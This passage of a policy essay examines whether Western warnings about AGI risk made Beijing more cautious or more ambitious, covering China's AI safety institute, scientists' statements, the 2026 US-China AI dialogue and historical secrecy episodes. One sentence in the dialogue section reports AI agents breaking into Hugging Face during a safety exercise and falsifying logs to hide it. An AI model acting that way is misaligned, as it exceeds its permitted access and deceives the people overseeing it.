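Their evidence is better for the Bletchley summit than for the extinction statement. They treat the statement mostly as a sign that Chinese experts were becoming concerned, but they could trace an effect of the summit. Britain and America announced the first safety institutes there, and some Chinese advisers wanted one too. The advisers said so publicly in June 2024, on a panel at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. They were responding to Max Tegmark, who had helped to organise the pause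 letter.

A month later the Party's leadership set out its plans for the next five years. They included "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", mentioned in the context of pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explanation listed risks to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, nearly the same risks the State Council had listed in 2017. But a senior official in Jiangsu province, writing about the same goal in *People's Daily*, called for research on "frontier safety technology".

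Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute. CnAISDA avoided a choice between them because it was formed as a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank.

CnAISDA's founding document calls for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and set early warning thresholds for systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India had announced their own institutes the month before without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's founders could have done the same if they had only wanted a seat at international meetings.

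The Carnegie study identifies the advisers and traces them from foreign meetings to a Chinese institution whose founding text mentions catastrophic AI risk. Critics have no evidence this strong for the claim that warnings taught Beijing the strategic value of AGI. It is still the researchers' judgement that foreign events made the subject legitimate, and some of the people they interviewed may have had a stake in believing it.

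### What the scientists say

The most alarming statements come from Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 that people now knew how to make a new species "many, many, times more powerful than we are", and that it would eliminate them if they did nothing. Xi had praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter. Yao and Xue also helped write the international warnings. Their 2024 article in the journal *Science*, written with Yoshua Bengio and others, warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

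Zeng Yi signed the extinction statement and sits on a national committee on AI governance. China Daily published his call to keep AI from becoming an arms race. He and Xue also took part in a 2026 panel hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders. Such appearances are weak evidence of what either man tells Chinese officials.

Logogram's newsletter post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three scientists who are less well known abroad. Of these, Zhang Bo, who helped found the AI field in China in the 1970s, seems to owe the least to Western writers on catastrophe. He started from the technical faults of neural networks, which he considers unreliable and hard to explain. In a 2022 speech he said that people had expected to lose control of robots once they were nearly as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary.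 He was thinking mainly of bias and deepfakes, and he dismissed the idea that someone might use AI to create weapons. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise such problems.

Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, thinks safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the line they would make if plotted against each other. His laboratory's plan for safe AGI includes models that keep revising their understanding of human values, which Logogram compares to Stuart Russell's view that a machine should stay uncertain about what people want. The ideas are similar, but the plan's acknowledged inspiration is Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", a theory of causal reasoning that has nothing to do with extinction.

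Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, has the clearest connection to the Western warnings. He co-wrote the 2021 paper that cited Bostrom, and he signed the pause letter. In 2025 he claimed that the letter was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Logogram finds this implausible, since OpenAI had released other major models in the meantime.

The post describes these scientists as broadly reasonable but often vague. The 2021 paper, for example, sometimes uses "consciousness" to mean something like the ability to learn efficiently, and elsewhere to mean a machine's evasion of human control. The post suggests that such ideas have not faced much rigorous debate. Some experts may also comment on AI safety to look farsighted. But the three men were probably not trying to reassure foreigners, because most of their statements were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms or to Chinese audiences, and were not promoted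 abroad.

### What officials say

Officials' statements of restraint deserve more suspicion, because many of them had a foreign audience. For example, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang promised to avoid unrestrained competition, and in a March 2025 speech Xie Feng, the ambassador to Washington, said AI might open "Pandora's box" and urged China and the United States to cooperate.

The Politburo's April 2025 study session is better evidence, because its official summary also gives instructions to officials at home. The summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues infer that CnAISDA's members may be influencing the leadership. The timing fits, since CnAISDA had launched in Paris two months earlier, but Xi had wanted AI to be controllable since 2018 and could have asked for monitoring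 systems without their influence.

### The dialogue with Washington

Talks between the two governments became more regular in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In September, officials discussed AI during trade consultations, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. At a summit in Washington a few days later, the two leaders agreed to set up a standing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

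The Americans named the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name is no evidence that Xi has accepted Bostrom's idea of superintelligence.

Recent accidents gave both governments a more immediate reason to talk than the letters of 2023. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American state broadcaster VOA, reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise that summer and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Paul Triolo told VOA that a break-in like this would be a likely reason for one government to alert the other. In Sheehan's terms, the accidents were the change in the real world, and the warnings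 had given officials a way to understand it.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later neither government had announced a separate date, and nobody had said publicly who would run the incident channel or what would count as an incident. China's summary of the plan did not list model testing.

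Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more coordination to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Bessent later said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

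The governments may be counting the Shenzhen conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met quietly. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry publicly confirmed that the new Board of Trade had held its first session on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Reasons for doubt

China's conduct doesn't fit very well with the suspicion that it talks about AI safety to slow everyone down and buy time, or with the idea that it fears AGI enough to want everyone to stop. A country that is behind in a race does gain from a general slowdown, and Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a panel that America still leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. But in September 2026, Chinese state newspapers attacked Amodei's call for slower development, although the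 chip controls he also wanted gave them another reason to reject it. The dialogue that Beijing joined that month concerns risks, benefits and alerts, with no public mention of limits on development.

Chinese leaders do have a narrower reason to sound cooperative: they want to prevent more chip controls. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two days later Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen with unusual warmth. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". Agreeing that humans should control AI is an easy way to keep relations friendly.

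Official promises about AI are also hard to interpret because 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". An official who promises "AI 安全" may have censorship in mind. China's 2023 rules on chatbots and other generative AI require companies to carry out 安全 assessments, which focus on politically sensitive content. Some Chinese institutions test for both kinds of danger. Singer and colleagues found that tests by CnAISDA's members range from checking whether a model harms China's national image to checking whether it could help someone make dangerous chemicals.

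Beijing also puts growth first. CnAISDA's English name lists "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who announced the association in Paris, defended open-source AI after Bengio warned that publishing ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She said that open models may be easier to misuse, but that their transparency helps people find problems. Her argument is reasonable, and it also suits leading Chinese developers, most of which offer open-source models.

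### What Beijing has paid

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of caution than speeches, and Beijing has taken few of them. The Carnegie study describes the situation in June 2025, so some of the first three entries below may be out of date.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CnAISDA | Nobody | No separate staff or budget by June 2025, and no role in testing models |
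| Safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent | The signatories, voluntarily | Whatever each company chooses to spend |
| Rules on generative AI, 2023 | Companies, by law | Assessments, mainly of political content |
| Channel for AI incidents, 2026 | Both governments, in principle | Little so far, as staffing and thresholds are unsettled |

Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, which suggests that the government values it mainly for taking part in international meetings. Singer and colleagues agree, but think the founders' own concern is genuine.

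The company commitments do show a foreign idea gaining acceptance in China. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers from several countries promised to define levels of risk at which they would act. One Chinese company signed then, and two more signed later. An alliance guided by China's industry ministry also wrote a Chinese version, which attracted the 17 signatories.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has put significant resources into safety, and Logogram credits it with much of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. Huang's BAAI has not produced much of this research, although he has said that people should invest as much in responding to the risks as in their passion for development.

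The incident channel could become a commitment that Beijing has to make sacrifices to keep. Triolo points out that both governments would first need laws or rules that make their AI companies report serious accidents. If Beijing required DeepSeek or Alibaba to do so, and then told Washington about a failure that embarrassed a national champion, it would be putting caution ahead of the company's reputation. American policy has also made cooperation harder. Washington has put BAAI, one of CnAISDA's main members, on a trade blacklist, which makes it difficult for American institutions to work with it.

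### One belief, two responses

People who warn about loss of control claim that someone may be able to build AGI, that it would be extremely powerful, and that its makers might not be able to control it. An official must believe all three claims to be cautious for the reasons that Hinton and Bostrom gave. To want a race, he needs to believe only the first two, if he is also confident that China could control AGI or afraid of what a rival would do with it. So every official whom the warnings made cautious has also accepted two of the beliefs that could make him want AGI, whereas an official who thinks AGI is a fantasy has no reason to fear it or to race for it.

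CnAISDA's founding document is evidence that well-connected people in China take existential risk seriously, and therefore that they think future AI could be immensely powerful. This makes it harder to use CnAISDA to defend the warnings. Yao's remark about a new species is a warning, but a listener could remember only how powerful the species would be.

Huang has expressed both caution and ambition about AGI. In 2015, before he signed any warning, he hoped that a machine "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted that it might turn out to be an angel or a devil. He later described AGI as a guardian of human civilisation that would go into space while people watched over the Earth. He supported a pause in 2023, but when an interviewer asked in 2025 whether progress in capability conflicted with progress in safety, he said that one should build stronger shields rather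 than blunt a spear for being too sharp. The Politburo's study session in April 2025 combined caution and ambition in the same way, because Xi also told members to win the advantage in AI.

There is clearer evidence that the warnings made the Chinese government more cautious than that they alerted it to AGI's strategic value. The line about AGI in the Five-Year Plan can be traced to a Beijing city document and to Chinese researchers, while the origins of CnAISDA include a British summit, foreign institutes and a conversation with Tegmark. Part of this difference may arise because governments advertise their caution and tend to hide their military plans. But Chinese companies and cities have been open about wanting AGI, and they have not cited Western warnings as the reason.

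Neither effect seems large compared with Beijing's desire for economic growth. China's internet regulator published a strict draft of its rules on generative AI a few weeks after the pause letter. The final rules came out in July 2023, after the extinction statement, but they were looser than the draft and gave development and safety equal weight, because the government wanted to revive the economy after its COVID-19 lockdowns.

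## Would silence have worked better?

By 2023, silence would probably have helped very little, because AI companies were announcing that they meant to build AGI and releasing products that made the ambition believable. It might have helped more a decade earlier, when few people took the idea seriously. Critics who blame the warnings for alerting China seldom say what the people who gave them should have done instead. Four episodes, three involving weapons and one involving AGI, help answer that question. In each, people may have become more interested in a dangerous technology because others had warned about it, lied about it or stopped writing about it.

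### A message from Kabul

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent a message to Muhammad Atif, who ran al-Qaeda's military committee. He wrote of biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", and said the enemy had done so by repeatedly voicing concern that people could make them from easily available materials. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, found the message on computers he bought in Kabul in late 2001, which the seller said had been stolen from Atif's office. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program* quotes it.

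This is a first-hand account of warnings acting as an attention hazard. No comparable sentence about AGI has come to light in a Chinese document. Zawahiri had also been reading Western books on the subject, and he sent Atif a list of others to find. One was *Peace or Pestilence* (1949) by Theodor Rosebury, an American microbiologist who had worked on his country's wartime germ weapons. Rosebury meant the book, subtitled *Biological Warfare and How to Avoid It*, as a warning.

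The enemy Zawahiri had in mind may have been William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. A photograph of him with the bag was allegedly found in Afghanistan. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, instead thought al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction began with the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

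Al-Qaeda wanted weapons of mass destruction before Cohen's warnings. The organisation its leaders set up in the early 1990s included a committee for them, and Harmouch (2026) calls their acquisition a longstanding ambition that the leaders saw as an obligation. Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* draws on a manuscript by a man who claimed to have sat on al-Qaeda's ruling council. By his account, the leaders wanted a deterrent against the United States and tried for nuclear weapons first because those would deter best. The warnings seem to have made biological weapons a higher priority among the weapons al-Qaeda already wanted, and the weak form of the critics' claim is that warnings about AGI likewise raised its priority in Beijing.

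Al-Qaeda might have become interested in biological weapons without the warnings, since Aum Shinrikyo had already tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993. But Zawahiri's own account is better evidence than a guess about what he would otherwise have done.

The warnings did little to help al-Qaeda. Zawahiri and Atif began their programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The Pakistani microbiologist Zawahiri recruited could not obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax and complained about money, and Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree and had to abandon the laboratory when American-led forces attacked in October 2001.

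Zawahiri was attracted by the mistaken claim that biological weapons were easy to make. Nobody in the debate on AGI tells governments that it is cheap. Al-Qaeda failed because it lacked the right bacteria, scientists and money. A country trying to build AGI would need advanced chips and engineers who know how to use them, so restricting access to these may matter more than restricting what people say about AGI. But such restrictions also signal that the technology is important, as the American chip controls did.

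### A lie told to Moscow

In the second case, the American government itself told a rival that a dangerous technology was worth pursuing. On 25 November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. In *Polyakov's Run*, the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff (2000) described how American intelligence undermined this announcement by passing Moscow false reports that the programme was continuing in secret. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was spying for the Americans, was among those who passed on the reports.

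The FBI and the US Army had been misleading Soviet intelligence about American research since the mid-1960s, according to the biological weapons specialist Milton Leitenberg in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. He calls the later reports "incomprehensibly foolish". The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in 1971, and the agencies stopped it by the middle of that year. At the end of that year, the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The following April, the Soviet Union signed the treaty that banned such weapons.

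Leitenberg has become more doubtful that the reports caused the expansion, although the order of events suggests they did. In 2012 he and Raymond Zilinskas published a history of the Soviet programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their suggestion that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book, says more mildly that the deception may have reinforced something the Soviets already believed. U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) records Leitenberg's testimony to Congress that, after interviewing former Soviet officials and the scientists who ran the programme, he had concluded that the deception did not affect Moscow's decision to violate the treaty.

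Leitenberg had seen Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 that never mention the false reports, but these are weak evidence about a decision taken in 1971. His informants, who knew about the decision itself, were a better source. In slides for a talk at the University of Maryland (2013), he noted that none of them had ever heard of the false reports and that no account of the decision mentions them.

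In 1971 four senior Soviet scientists wrote to the Central Committee proposing that molecular genetics could produce weapons that older methods could not. Leitenberg thinks they mainly wanted money for genetic research. The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928, before any other country except possibly France, and the American withdrawal gave it a chance to get ahead. Moscow would therefore probably have expanded the programme even without Polyakov's reports. KGB officers did tell scientists that the Americans were doing the same work, but they never produced evidence, so the claim may have served only to justify the programme.

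Accurate American publications helped the Soviets much more. Rosebury's books stressed spreading germs through the air, which became the main Soviet method. The Pentagon published technical details of its bomblets, and Soviet designers apparently copied them.

The false reports resemble racing talk more than risk warnings, because they concerned what a rival was doing rather than how dangerous the technology was. They also show how long influence can remain uncertain. Leitenberg had accounts from defectors, Politburo papers and interviews with the people in charge, but four decades later he still had to rely on judgement. Nobody has comparable evidence about Beijing's decisions on AI.

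### The papers that stopped appearing

Physicists tried silence before the Second World War. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in America, saw that a chain reaction might be possible if splitting uranium atoms released neutrons. He wanted to keep any such result from the Germans, so he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. In March he argued with Enrico Fermi, who thought they should publish. Joliot's group published its results that spring, and Szilard's attempt failed.

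Secrecy worked better once governments enforced it. APS News (2024) describes a request in spring 1946 to release papers that physicists had withheld during the war. A Soviet physicist had already noticed their absence.

Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover that uranium atoms can split spontaneously, was a lieutenant in the Red Army in 1942 when he came across recent foreign journals. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that he saw no articles on nuclear subjects and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too. The Nuclear Museum also lists a letter that year to Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet project. In the version on JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, the clue was that no American had responded to the paper announcing Flerov's discovery.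 As a specialist, Flerov knew what publications to expect, so he was well placed to notice either kind of silence.

Soviet leaders would almost certainly have learned of the bomb without Flerov. The bookseller's blog reports that Peter Kapitza, a leading Soviet physicist, said in 1941 that a bomb could be made that would kill millions. Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work by 1943, when the army recalled Flerov from the front. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* argues that Stalin and his foreign minister still thought atomic bombs would matter relatively little in a full-scale war, and that Moscow stepped up its research because America used the bomb against Japan. The bombing therefore had a bigger effect than either the silence or Flerov's letter.

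The silence still had some value because it kept measurements and designs from the Soviets, who had to steal what they could not work out. Szilard had wanted to hide a result of that kind in 1939. People who think the AGI warnings were a mistake wish the people who gave them had hidden the general idea that the technology matters, which is much harder to protect. Any competent physicist could have worked out that uranium mattered, and Kapitza did.

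### Altman's compliment

The fourth episode is the only one about AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, has argued for many years that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone considered the subject respectable, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

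Altman may not have been entirely serious. Yudkowsky had been blaming people like Altman for the end of humanity he predicted, and Smoking Robot took the post as a jab in return. Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. digitalwalaindia's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a repost of a press article, says he may have been trolling.

Altman's taunt may still be accurate, since he co-founded OpenAI and knew why it was started, although he knew less about DeepMind. But he also had a reason to share the blame with his critic. He did not say that OpenAI would never have existed without Yudkowsky, and by 2015 progress in machine learning was attracting money and talent for ordinary commercial reasons. Without the warnings, somebody would probably have founded a laboratory with the same goal, perhaps some years later.

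This is the critics' best precedent. Yudkowsky built no AI products, so if Altman meant what he said, a person who only gave warnings could have helped create the company whose chatbot caught the Politburo's attention. The direct effect of the warnings would have been on Californian founders and investors, who could act on an unfashionable idea at once without anyone's approval.

### How much can silence save?

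The four episodes differ most in how likely the audience was to learn the same thing from someone else. A simple formula makes this explicit:

**expected acceleration = r(1 − q)m**

Here *r* is the chance that the warnings reached decision-makers, *q* is the chance that another signal would have alerted them anyway, and *m* is how many months the warnings brought a Chinese effort forward if no other signal would have alerted them. The numbers in the table are illustrative and assume that *m* is 24.

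| Chance of another signal (*q*) | Acceleration if *r* = 0.5 | Acceleration if *r* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.9 | 1.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 0.99 | 0.12 months | 0.24 months |

The result depends less on whether Chinese officials read the warnings than on *q*. Raising the chance that the warnings reached them from 0.5 to 1 only doubles the result, whereas raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 divides it by five.

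For the open letters of 2023, *q* must have been high. ChatGPT had come out months before the first of them, and the chip controls earlier still. In December 2022, Altman had written publicly of "scary moments as we move towards AGI-level systems" and of upsides that made the challenges worth facing. AI companies have continued to attract this kind of attention. In January 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan 2025) reported that he was trying to calm rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. Officials who read Western letters about AI were also the most likely to notice ChatGPT, so *q* was even higher for them.

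The formula is less reliable for Bostrom's book because it assumes the other signal arrived at the same time as the warning. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. An official who read the book promptly could have had more than a year's start on one who waited for the match. If *g* is the gap in months between the warning and the other signal, the expected acceleration becomes r[(1 − q)m + qg]. With *r* at 0.5, *q* at 0.9, *m* at 24 and an illustrative gap of six months, the result is 3.9 months instead of 1.2. But few Chinese specialists took part in the Western debate at that time, so *r* was probably much lower. With *r* at 0.1, the result is less than a month.

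Starting a programme a month earlier may also bring the finished system forward by less than a month. A Chinese laboratory that wants to build AGI but lacks the chips may spend most of the extra time waiting for them.

### What the warnings could gain

The loss critics point to is only half of the calculation, because the warnings were meant to slow the technology down or make it safer. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the warnings had a 10 per cent chance of producing laws or voluntary restraint that delayed the most dangerous systems by a year. The expected gain is 1.2 months, which cancels the loss when *q* is 0.9. If *q* were 0.5, the warnings would need a 50 per cent chance of producing that delay to break even.

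Such a gain is not guaranteed. The laboratories did not stop after the pause letter. Months of delay are also a poor measure of what the warnings achieved in China, where their best-documented effects were an institute and some official attention to catastrophic risk. A safety test or a channel for reporting accidents might prevent a disaster without delaying AI development.

Slowing American companies by a month also has a different effect from speeding up China by a month. While American companies lead, slowing them delays the first AGI, but speeding up China only narrows their lead. How much that loss matters depends on whether the leader would use its lead for safety, which Aschenbrenner and his critics dispute.

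### Telling governments in private

A private warning avoids publicity, but it can still lead a government to build the weapon it fears a rival might get. In 1939, after failing to get his colleagues to keep quiet, Szilard took the initiative in bringing the uranium experiments to President Roosevelt's attention. According to the editor's introduction to Szilard in *To Stalin*, this first step led to the mobilisation that produced the atomic bomb.

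Private advice about AGI could do the same to an American administration, and Beijing would soon see the response in export controls or a national project. Outsiders also cannot correct advice they never hear. Altman's claim to intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" became public only because people later told journalists. If he had made it in a newspaper, China specialists could have asked for his evidence the next day.

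Private channels suit particular facts better than they suit general warnings. A researcher who discovers how to make a model design a pathogen should tell the developer and the authorities before publishing, because there is a specific method to protect and few people need to know it.

### Choosing what to warn about

Advocates could also have warned that people might lose control of AGI without promising that whoever built it would rule the world. The pause letter came close. The evidence from China is moderately encouraging, since people there who cited warnings about losing control, such as Gao Wen's team and the two *PLA Daily* authors, mostly used them to argue for control.

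A warning about losing control of AI still implies that AGI would be powerful, but it can weaken a Chinese official's confidence that his government could control a superintelligence. An open letter cannot remove his fear of what the Americans might do, however it is worded. That would take a commitment from Washington that Beijing could verify.

A vivid way of putting something can provoke a reaction that a dry account would not, which Bostrom calls an "evocation hazard". Cohen's bag of sugar may be an example. Hendrycks's comparison of AI with the atomic bomb could be another, because states both feared the bomb and wanted it. Comparing AI to a pathogen escaping from a laboratory would suggest only a danger to its owner.

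People who believe that AGI could give one country a decisive advantage would be less honest if they left this out, because the public might want to know it when deciding whom to trust with AGI. Advocates could reasonably answer that they need not open with the claim, or repeat it as a certainty when specialists dispute it. Writers who think the claim is false would help more by saying so than by leaving it out.

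### Writing for Chinese readers

The Future of Life Institute could have published its pause letter in Chinese at little expense. Chinese newspapers and bloggers would then have had an authorised text, and readers could have compared it with any version that editors had cut to change its emphasis. Foreign scientists can also make the case more directly to people who advise the government, as Stuart Russell did in an article on the Tsinghua website and Max Tegmark did at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

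Szilard tried a bolder version in 1947, when he published an open letter to Stalin about how he could take the initiative to break the deadlock between the United States and the Soviet Union. Szilard would have preferred to send it privately, but could not get permission under the Logan Act, which restricts private Americans from dealing with foreign governments over disputes with the United States. The letter did not stop the Soviet Union from testing its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Scientists who explain technical risks to other scientists have a better chance of success than one man writing to a dictator about world politics, and they face fewer legal obstacles.

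Addressing Chinese readers directly raises *r*, which is harmful under the formula above only because the formula assumes that a warning speeds up the officials it reaches. If the warning makes them more careful, *m* is negative, and reaching more of them helps. The outcome depends on the message and the messenger. Chinese state media treated Amodei and Zeng Yi very differently, which suggests that a writer who wants Beijing to listen will do better to leave plans to contain China out of the essay, and that a Chinese scientist will usually do better than a foreigner.

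### The case against silence

Silence works only if nearly everyone keeps it. Szilard needed only a few physicists who knew one another to agree to keep quiet, with a war approaching, and Joliot's group published anyway. Thousands of people in many countries might warn about AGI. If 30 of them, for example, each independently had a 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all 30 would do so would be about 21 per cent.

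Bostrom's point about clumsy suppression applies here too. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. If researchers who had spent years writing about superintelligence suddenly stopped, their silence might interest a Chinese analyst as much as the missing papers interested Flerov.

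The companies would also have had to stay silent, and they had products to sell and investors to persuade. Altman later said he lost the most sleep over the possibility that launching ChatGPT had already been "something really bad". *AI #16*, a newsletter issue that quotes him, suggested that any mistake might have been getting everyone excited about AI. Silence from Hinton and Bengio would not have undone that excitement. Beijing would still have heard the companies describe how powerful AGI would be, but much less about the danger of losing control of it.

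Bostrom also worried that serious academics avoid subjects that attract cranks, leaving important questions unexamined. If careful scientists had kept quiet about AGI risk, salesmen and eccentrics would have dominated the public discussion, and officials in every country would have had good reason to ignore it.

People in democracies also have a claim to know about a risk that others are taking on their behalf. A legislature cannot openly require safety tests or limit the training of dangerous systems if the reason for the law is secret. The public may decide that the benefits are worth the risk, but it cannot consent if experts keep the risk from it.

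The Soviet germ programme shows what can happen when almost nobody outside a programme knows enough to object. Military officials habitually lied about it to Mikhail Gorbachev and the Politburo. The Politburo began discussing the destruction of the weapons stockpiles in November 1986, but the military and the programme's managers obtained one extension after another, while advanced research continued. The American deception of 1969 to 1971 also depended on secrecy. By Leitenberg's account, the National Security Council did not know that another part of the government was telling Moscow the Americans were still making germ weapons, and the deception ended after someone who had attended an FBI briefing told the council.
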